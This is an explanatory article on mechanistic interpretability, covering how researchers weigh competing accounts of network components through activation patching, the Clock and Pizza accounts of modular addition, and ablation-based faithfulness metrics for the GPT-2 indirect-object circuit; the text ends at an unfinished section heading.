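# How interpretability research chooses between competing mechanistic accounts of the same component

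## What a mechanistic account claims, and how two accounts can compete

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs, and which of its parts run it. The algorithm comes from a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the network's parameters). Developers design that process but do not write the algorithm, so they mostly cannot describe how the network works inside. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the job to that of a programmer who has only a compiled program and wants readable source code back.

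Researchers often explain the same part of a network differently. One group may describe a layer as a store of facts, while another describes it as a step in a calculation. Each description is an account, meaning a claim about what a component computes and how its parts compute it. A component is whatever part of the network is being described, which may be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a group of these.

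### A transformer in miniature

Most of the disputes concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a very small hypothetical transformer that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", which is enough to show the parts involved.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. So there is one vector for "Nobel" and one for "Peace". Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update in layer $l$ as

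$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h$ is the vector at one position, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $f$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.)

Attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for that token and each one before it, and then adds

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

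to the residual stream at $i$. Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. The weights settle where the head copies from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies. In the toy model, one head in the first layer puts all its weight on the previous token, so it copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".

A feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a value for each of many neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each value, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the product back to the position's vector. One neuron in the toy model's second layer responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" and adds a vector that makes "Prize" more likely. Finally, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its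 vocabulary, and "Prize" gets the highest score.

Real models are much more complicated than the toy. GPT-3 had 96 layers, and Elhage and colleagues note that a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But the same terms apply. An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a given input. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. In the toy, the circuit is the head, the neuron and the paths that link them to the input and the output.

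Researchers probe circuits with ablation and patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, researchers save an activation while the model processes "The Louvre is in", paste it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome". Patching offers more control than zeroing. Both prompts are in English and state a location, so the swap changes only the landmark, whereas zeroing may remove all of this information at once.

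### Where and what

To describe the toy circuit is to claim both that these particular parts produce the behaviour and that they do so by copying one word and then recognising a pair. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these claims the "where" and the "what". In its example, an account of a vision network that recognises rectangles might assign edge detection to some modules, right-angle detection to others, and the check for four right angles at once to a last component.

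Formally, they treat an account as a pair $(S, \tau)$, where $S$ is the circuit and $\tau$ maps activations to values of the algorithm's variables. For instance, $\tau$ might map an activation above 0.6 to "a right angle is present". The mapping has to be consistent, meaning that running a step of the network and then applying $\tau$ must give the same result as applying $\tau$ first and then running the matching step of the algorithm.

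A mechanistic account has to match more than the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the account and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. For example, a description of how a child does long multiplication would correctly predict a pocket calculator's answers but not the steps it takes to reach them.

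Researchers can start with either the circuit or the algorithm. Some first search for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then try to interpret its parts. They usually score the circuit by circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the full model. Others first write down a candidate algorithm, then search the network's activations for places that might represent its variables. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe much the same divide as finding roles for components versus finding components for roles.

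In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) identify weaknesses in both orders of work. When researchers start by finding a circuit, they can automate the search, but interpreting the result takes a lot of manual effort. When they start from an algorithm, the alignment step can be rigorous, but they choose the candidates ad hoc, and for a complicated task it may be unclear how to write down even one. A good alignment also doesn't guarantee that the model runs the intended algorithm. Researchers who test a single candidate and get a good score learn little about the candidates that nobody proposed.

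### When two accounts conflict

Many accounts that seem to compete are compatible. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that a biologist can describe a neuron as firing or describe the ion channels that open and close when it fires, and neither description refutes the other. They object to the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and prefer to judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is fair, but accounts at different levels still have to fit together. If the coarse account includes a step that nothing in the fine one carries out, at least one of them is wrong. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the choice of level as a hypothesis that evidence from neighbouring levels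 can test.

Accounts can also differ in scope. *FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of claims about a visual model built on a map of neural wiring, concludes that a mechanistic claim should state the model family, the intervention, the way of representing the circuit and the trained solution for which it holds. Two claims that look opposed may concern different training runs, or different behaviours, since the same head could do one job in copying text and another in arithmetic.

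Méloux and colleagues' definition of conflict excludes these cases. Two accounts are incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and a way of simplifying the network, but describe different algorithms or the same algorithm in different locations.

The logic gate XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, makes a handy example. A network could compute "x or y" and "not both", and then require both of these. It could instead compute "x but not y" and "y but not x", and then accept either. The two algorithms agree on all four possible inputs. Now suppose that one researcher believes a certain neuron computes "x or y" and another believes that it computes "x but not y". Run the network on the input (1,1), save that neuron's activation, and paste it into a run on (0,0). On the first account the neuron now signals 1 where it used to signal 0, "not both" is still true, and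 the output should flip to 1. On the second account the neuron's value was 0 in both runs, so nothing should happen. That is a proper disagreement about one component, and an experiment can address it. (It won't always settle things: Méloux and colleagues found small trained networks in which incompatible accounts all pass the same tests.)

The part of the definition about location is more debatable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia language models a pure copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and an automated search returned 75 circuits. Functional tests gave no reliable evidence that the models copy rare tokens by a separate mechanism, even though the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger than those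 for common ones and had different connections. Connections found with one class of tokens also helped on the others, and in every model above the smallest, a core shared by most of the classes recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same pipeline did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, but it could have missed very small effects or specialisation at particular token positions.

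Two circuits can therefore differ in location and still describe the same computation. Whether they conflict depends on how much each researcher claims. Several sets of connections can each be sufficient for copying, but at most one can be the only place where copying happens. The measured overlap between two circuits is also an unreliable guide to whether they agree. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a pair of extracted graphs that shared many attention heads under a fixed top-ten rule, but far fewer when the researchers broke ties in the ranking at random.

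Sun and Toneva consider two accounts equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, a criterion that doesn't rely on overlap. They tested it on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They hand-built transformers for six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, made 100 variants of each, and compared the internal representations across variants. Their similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. This is encouraging for telling broad families of algorithms apart, but Sun and Toneva knew which algorithm each network implemented, which they wouldn't know for a trained language model.

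A conflict between two accounts can also be resolved by finding that both are partly right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out Texas and then look up its capital, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence. If it takes the intermediate step, changing that step should change the answer. The researchers therefore suppressed the internal features associated with Texas and activated ones associated with California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the two-step route exists and affects the output, but it does not rule out the shortcut. The researchers concluded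 that the two coexist, so an account that included only the two-step route would have been wrong even though it correctly predicted the result of the swap.

### Criteria for choosing, and the cost of choosing badly

Researchers mainly use three criteria to choose between conflicting accounts. Faithfulness under ablation measures how well the circuit still reproduces the full model's behaviour after everything outside it has been ablated. Prediction of interventions measures how accurately the account predicts what the model will do when someone changes an activation inside it, as in the XOR and Texas experiments. Compression measures how much the account shortens a description of the network, once the corrections for the account's mistakes are included in the length.

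A single result is unlikely to decide between competing accounts. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, the operation it performs. Ablation often establishes causal relevance, but several accounts of the causal role may fit the same effect.

The difference matters in practice because people want to use these accounts. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its parameters and predicting its behaviour in unseen situations among the aims of the field. Prediction matters most to anyone who has to certify a model. If Claude 3.5 Haiku finds state capitals in two steps, there is some reason to expect right answers about cities that never appeared in such a sentence during training. There is no such reason if it has memorised the sentence, and a test on Dallas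 alone would give the same result in both cases.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. Zeroing these neurons removes a constant signal that the answer depends on, rather than the model's knowledge of capitals, as Yavuz showed by replacing their activations with the values they take on other capital questions. The margin barely moved, because the neurons produce nearly the same output whatever the question. Editing them to change what the model says about Paris would probably have weakened its answers about every other capital too.

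A monitor can also fail by watching only one place in the model when another could produce the same behavior. In a second experiment, with two-step riddles and three slightly larger models, Yavuz patched groups of 12 neurons so that the model preferred the intermediate answer to the final one, for example "Simba" where the right answer was "Scar". This worked for 28 riddles. For 17 of them, the group contained at least two subsets with no neurons in common, each of which was enough to change the preference. Yavuz identified these subsets from the logits alone and did not check them by letting the models write out their answers.

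## Stating two accounts so that they can be tested against each other: the case of modular addition

Two accounts stated only in words are hard to test against each other, because researchers can usually interpret either one to fit whatever the network does. If both are stated as formulas that give numerical predictions, a researcher can look for an input on which the predictions differ and run the network on it.

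The best-known example concerns small networks that do modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 59, then 40 + 30 gives 11. The network receives $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 58, and produces a logit for every possible answer $c$. During training it learns a vector for each number, and along the right pair of directions these vectors often form a circle. On such a circle the number $a$ sits at

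$$\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. When $k = 1$, the numbers go around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. Other frequencies space them differently. A network usually learns several circles at once.

### Two formulas for one sum

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the first account, now known as the Clock, from a one-layer transformer. On this account the network adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, using two identities from school trigonometry:

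$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then compares the resulting point with the position of each candidate answer, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. This gives the logit

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The identities require the network to multiply something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. Attention heads can do this, because their weights depend on the tokens and multiply the vectors that the heads copy.

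Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second account that needs no multiplication. On the Pizza account the network simply averages the two vectors. The midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)$$

so its direction depends on $a+b$, but at half the angle the network needs. The cosine in front can also be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

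Absolute values fix both problems. They remove the sign, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ stays within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$, so a combination of absolute values roughly doubles the angle. The networks can build these from ReLU, the function in their feed-forward layers that replaces negative numbers with zero, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The logit comes out as approximately

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

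(Real networks use more terms. In one network that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons served a single circle, and other researchers have described such a layer as doing numerical integration.)

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint vector. If $a$ and $b$ are neighbours on the circle, the midpoint is near the rim and the signal is strong. If they are nearly opposite, the midpoint is near the centre and there is hardly any signal. Take the circle with $k = 1$ and two sums that both equal 42:

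| Pair | Clock logit for 42 | Pizza logit for 42 | Clock lead of 42 over 43 | Pizza lead of 42 over 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 22 (near) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| 36 and 6 (nearly opposite) | 1.000 | 0.027 | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |

Both accounts predict 42 in both rows, so accuracy can't distinguish them. But the Pizza logit for the right answer falls by a factor of about 37 between the rows, while the Clock logit stays the same.

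### What the trained networks did

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that both learned modular addition. Model A's attention heads give the two tokens the same fixed weight, so the heads can only add vectors. Model B has ordinary attention.

For Model A, the researchers restricted the learned vectors to one circle at a time and measured how much of the variation in all 59 × 59 × 59 logits each formula explained. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% and the Clock formula about 75%. A network that followed the Pizza formula exactly would still give the Clock formula a score of about 80%, because the two formulas share a factor and so rise and fall together. The 75% is therefore no evidence that Model A uses the Clock formula, though someone who had considered only that formula might have accepted it.

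The cut-down networks also failed differently. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of $a-b$. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a-b$. With three circles, Model A got 91.4% right and Model B got 100%. Several circles help a Pizza network because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on the others. For the inputs 36 and 6, for example, the extra factor is about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 on Model A's three main circles, which have frequencies 17, 3 and 44.

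To sort many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two metrics. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to $a$'s vector affects a logit in the same way as the same change to $b$'s vector. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two vectors, so 100% means that the gradients always point the same way. In a Pizza network only the sum of the vectors matters, so the score should be 100%. For the Clock formula, the similarity is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

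To compute distance irrelevance, Zhong and colleagues grouped the logits of correct answers by $a-b$ and divided the average spread within a group by the overall spread. An exact Pizza would score 0, because $a-b$ fully determines its correct logits. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The score would be undefined for an exact Clock, because its correct logits are all equal and the overall spread is therefore zero. Model B's correct logits, however, varied with $a+b$ on a single circle. Neither formula predicts this, and Zhong and colleagues attributed it to an imprecise final step.

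So Model A is close to a textbook Pizza. Model B clearly isn't one, but it is some way from a textbook Clock too.

The labels do not correspond to the two architectures. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention a network kept, low settings mostly gave Pizzas and high settings mostly gave Clocks, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. After several tries, they also got a Pizza from a very wide network with full attention (gradient symmetricity 0.995, distance irrelevance 0.156). Many circuits produce the Pizza pattern, because any symmetric sum of separate waves in $a$ and $b$ contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. The researchers therefore defined the Pizza by its outputs rather than by a particular circuit.

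### One algorithm for both networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of one algorithm, which they model on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

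Since 59 is prime, it has no such exact groups. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate ones instead. For example, Model A has neurons with frequency 15, and 59/15 is about 3.9, so a neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate group like this, and summing over several frequencies gives one answer a clearly higher score than the rest.

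The account rests on a formula for what a neuron in the first feed-forward layer receives before the ReLU (its pre-activation):

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ set which values of $a$ and $b$ the neuron prefers. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron. When they replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves of this kind, most networks kept 100% accuracy across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. The researchers calculated as well that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number it divides by), and this held in transformers for moduli from 7 to about 4,000.

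The account also explained why some embeddings had not looked circular. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings; the rest showed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues found that these shapes appear when a plot pairs two directions from different frequencies.

The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem itself has weaker support. For the modulus 66, networks were biased towards frequencies that correspond to exact groups. For 91, which also has exact groups, the feed-forward networks showed no such bias across 100,000 training runs. McCracken and colleagues count both results in favour of the account, so it doesn't predict whether networks will have this bias.

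It also has no bearing on the disagreement between Clock and Pizza. To calculate how many frequencies a network needs, McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, with no factor that depends on $a-b$. That is the Clock formula, which fits Model A badly. The poor fit doesn't matter for their purpose, because they say that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can carry out the same algorithm. Their claim is about the algorithm, and it is compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues measured.

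### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, conclude that networks with fixed and with learned attention use the same algorithm and equivalent representations, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. This claim is stronger than the previous one and, unlike it, conflicts with the earlier work.

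Their argument starts from the simple neuron. Suppose that all neurons of one frequency have equal phases, $\phi_L = \phi_R = \phi$. Then the formula expands to

$$N = \cos\phi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb)$$

The neurons carry only two independent numbers, the coordinates of $\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b$, however many neurons there are. Plotted for all pairs, these numbers fill a disc, as in the Pizza account. If the two phases instead vary independently, the neurons carry four numbers, $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this torus. A Clock would produce only a circle, with coordinates $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$.

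Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded Models A and B, which Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the pre-activations of one frequency group in each. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. The disc is surprising for Model B, the standard example of a Clock. In a network that receives the two vectors side by side, without first adding them or applying attention, the points formed a torus.

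They also trained many networks and recorded, for each neuron, the pair of inputs that excites it most. If a neuron has equal phases for the two inputs, that pair lies on the line $a = b$. Most neurons fell on or near the line in both the fixed-attention and learned-attention networks. These two kinds of network were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a measure of distance between distributions, and both were around 0.2 from the side-by-side networks. The size of the experiment is unclear, though large enough for this comparison either way. The main text reports 703 networks drawn from four architectures, while the appendix reports 703 of each, which would make 2,812.

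The theorem behind the disc and the torus can't count against the Clock by itself, because it assumes simple neurons, which by definition contain no product of $a$ and $b$. The case against the Clock depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption, and some don't, according to an appendix. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also carry a wave in $a+b$, which the Clock needs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a weak non-linearity.

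Their treatment of the older metrics is less convincing. They recomputed gradient symmetricity on every triple of $a$, $b$ and $c$, where Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100 triples, and found that the two architectures overlap and that neither metric always distinguishes them. But the metrics were meant to separate algorithms, and Zhong and colleagues had already found a Pizza in a network with full attention, so some overlap between architectures is expected. The appendix also describes the gap between the architectures as small, but its table lists a distance of 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, labelled "very strong", and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Both gaps are statistically significant.

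### Whether a shared disc refutes a difference in logits

Zhong and colleagues mostly looked at the network's outputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues at the inputs to the first layer of neurons. Two networks could have similar inputs to that layer and still produce different outputs, so the shared disc doesn't contradict the measured difference in logits.

But the first layer constrains the logits, so it isn't enough to say that each side is right at its own level. For any positive $s$, $\text{ReLU}(sx) = s\,\text{ReLU}(x)$. If the neurons received only the disc, then halving the length of the midpoint vector would halve every neuron's output, ignoring the neurons' biases and the direct path around the layer. The circle's contribution to the logits would then shrink towards zero for nearly opposite pairs, as in the Pizza formula. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues similarly infer that the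 logits of both kinds of network must depend on $a-b$. But Model B's accuracy on a single circle did not depend on $a-b$, and its distance irrelevance was 0.85.

Model B therefore probably uses something besides the disc, and the neurons with a wave in $a+b$ are the obvious candidates. They could matter a great deal while adding less than 1% to the variation, because the disc gives almost no signal for nearly opposite pairs, and a weak second signal would be enough to determine the answer for those pairs. If so, Model B has mostly the first-layer geometry of a Pizza but produces outputs mostly like a Clock's. Its gradient symmetricity of 33%, well above the zero of an exact Clock, is consistent with this mixture.

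Researchers could check this by stripping everything except the disc from Model B's pre-activations and seeing whether its correct logits start to follow $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. McCracken and colleagues ran a similar replacement test, but they recorded accuracy, for which the two accounts predict the same result.

Later papers haven't settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms for the task, along with the work that unifies them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as running the Clock.

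### Comparing networks without stating the account

Much of this dispute is about whether two networks do the same thing, a question that doesn't strictly require a formula for either. Sun and Toneva treat two accounts as equivalent when the same networks implement both, and they turned this question into a test called Congruity.

To run the test, the researchers find components of the first network that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They alter these components to produce variants that should share the original's account, whatever it is. They then check whether the first network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, measuring closeness by how well linear maps can turn each set of representations into the other. They repeat this many times, and also with the networks' roles swapped. The score is 0 if each network is always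 closer to its own variants, and 1 if the variants have no advantage over the other network, in which case the two networks count as sharing an account.

Sun and Toneva tried this on language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 models, an older family from OpenAI, solve the task one way and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The method recovered this known difference without using a description of either circuit. However, two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against particular GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not explain why.

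They did not apply it to modular addition, where the answer would depend on which representations were compared. The first-layer pre-activations of Models A and B would probably look alike, since a linear map can turn one disc into another, but later representations might differ.

Sun and Toneva prove that researchers cannot avoid some choice of this kind. If researchers may describe networks at any level they like, then any two networks with the same outputs share an account, which treats the whole network as a single step from input to output. They also show that for any two such networks there is a third that runs both side by side and averages the results, so the accounts of both networks are true of it. Zhong and colleagues suspect something similar happens in practice, with some of their networks running a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. A researcher would then have to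 choose between the two accounts for each circle separately.

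## Measuring faithfulness by ablation

In both the Clock and Pizza accounts, the same parts of a small network do the adding. A language model has many more parts, so researchers first have to establish which ones matter for a behaviour. They usually do this by measuring the faithfulness of a proposed circuit.

The test takes three measurements on the same prompts. The researcher scores the full model, often by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Then the researcher replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit and scores the model again. A third run, which replaces the circuit's own activations too, gives a baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, combine the three scores as

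$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, $m(C)$ that of the circuit and $m(\emptyset)$ the baseline. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0, the circuit's is 3.3 and the baseline is 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.80. Leaving out the baseline would give 0.83, and the circuit would get credit for a preference that the model keeps even when nothing in it is intact.

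### A circuit for indirect objects

The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

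The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then copy the name they attend to, which is now "Mary". Two other heads, the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

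On average, the full model preferred the right name by 3.56 logits. When the researchers ablated every head outside the circuit, this preference shrank by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. (They did not subtract a baseline.)

Before this test, Wang and colleagues had knocked out all the name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. They called these heads backup name movers, and eight of them are among the circuit's 26 heads.

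The general problem is easiest to see in a toy case. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gets the right answer if either works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, but an account that mentions only one is missing half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore defined completeness. If $F$ is the average logit difference, a circuit $C$ is complete when

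$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of its components. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. In the toy case, take $K$ to be all of $C_1$. An account that names only $C_1$ has nothing left, while the model still works through $C_2$.

They also required minimality, meaning that the circuit has no idle parts. For each component $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

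$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. Removing a part of $C_1$ makes no difference until $C_2$ has gone.

Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. In the completeness test, random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

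Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with no backup or negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the naive circuit was the better account, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

### What each kind of ablation tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate, plus the choice of metric. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

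Ablating a node changes what a component sends to everything after it, while ablating an edge changes only what it sends to one other component. Node ablation can therefore test whether certain heads matter, but a researcher who claims that they matter because of particular connections needs to ablate edges. Similarly, a researcher who claims that a head does its work at the last token needs to test that position separately from the rest.

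The value that replaces an ablated activation determines how much of the behaviour the circuit has to explain. Zeroing also removes information that every prompt shares, so a circuit for indirect objects would have to include the components that make the model predict a name at all. An average over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

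Replacing an activation with its value from another prompt also preserves what the prompts have in common, but it can add evidence for a different answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a task in which Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When averages replaced all the activations, the model got about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. When the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because they all carried evidence for the wrong sport.

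Researchers can also run the model on an altered prompt and restore the circuit's activations from the original prompt. This tests whether the circuit can bring the behaviour back, but the restored activations may also affect the output through connections outside the circuit.

The logit difference metric measures only the preference between two answers. Accuracy records whether the model still prefers the right answer, but not by how much. KL divergence measures how much the whole next-token distribution has changed, so it also penalises changes unrelated to those two answers.

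Miller and colleagues repeated the indirect-object test with different ways of ablating. The original 87% came from ablating nodes with averages at the token positions named in the circuit. Ablating edges at those positions, which better matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median score well over 100%. Replacing activations with ones from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Some alternatives gave scores below 0%.

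The faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the full model's, or divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, and the other order gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many particular sentences.

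Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the right one. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler produced from a known program, so they did not need to reverse-engineer it. At each position, it computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the edge removes this information and breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under the first kind of ablation but not the second.

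An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods did not account for this. It used zero ablation to define the correct circuit, while the methods replaced activations with values from other inputs, and they seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

A faithfulness score such as "87%" means little unless the ablation method is reported with it. The scores are not arbitrary, however, because two scores are comparable if they come from the same procedure, and the claim being tested determines some of the choices in that procedure.

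### Scores above 1

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70m continues fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". If the politician signed the bill, a comma should come next. If "the bill" begins a new clause, the next word could be "was". Their circuit consisted of 65 features from sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. They report a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that with only this circuit intact, the preference between the two continuations, measured from the baseline, was about three and a half times as strong as in the full model.

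Hanna and Mueller say the likely reason is that the circuit left out many features with the opposite effect. Suppose some features add 5 to a logit difference and others subtract 3, for a total of 2, and the baseline is zero. A circuit with all of the positive effect but only 1 unit of the negative effect reaches 4, so it scores 4/2, or 2.0. Consistent with this explanation, the actual score moved towards 1, though not steadily, as they added weaker features, and it came close only after they had added many hundreds. They also calculated the ratio for each sentence and then averaged the ratios, so a few sentences with very small denominators may have inflated the score.

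Such omissions can also cancel out. In the same example, a circuit that missed 2 units on each side would score a perfect 1.0.

### Compensation and unnatural activations

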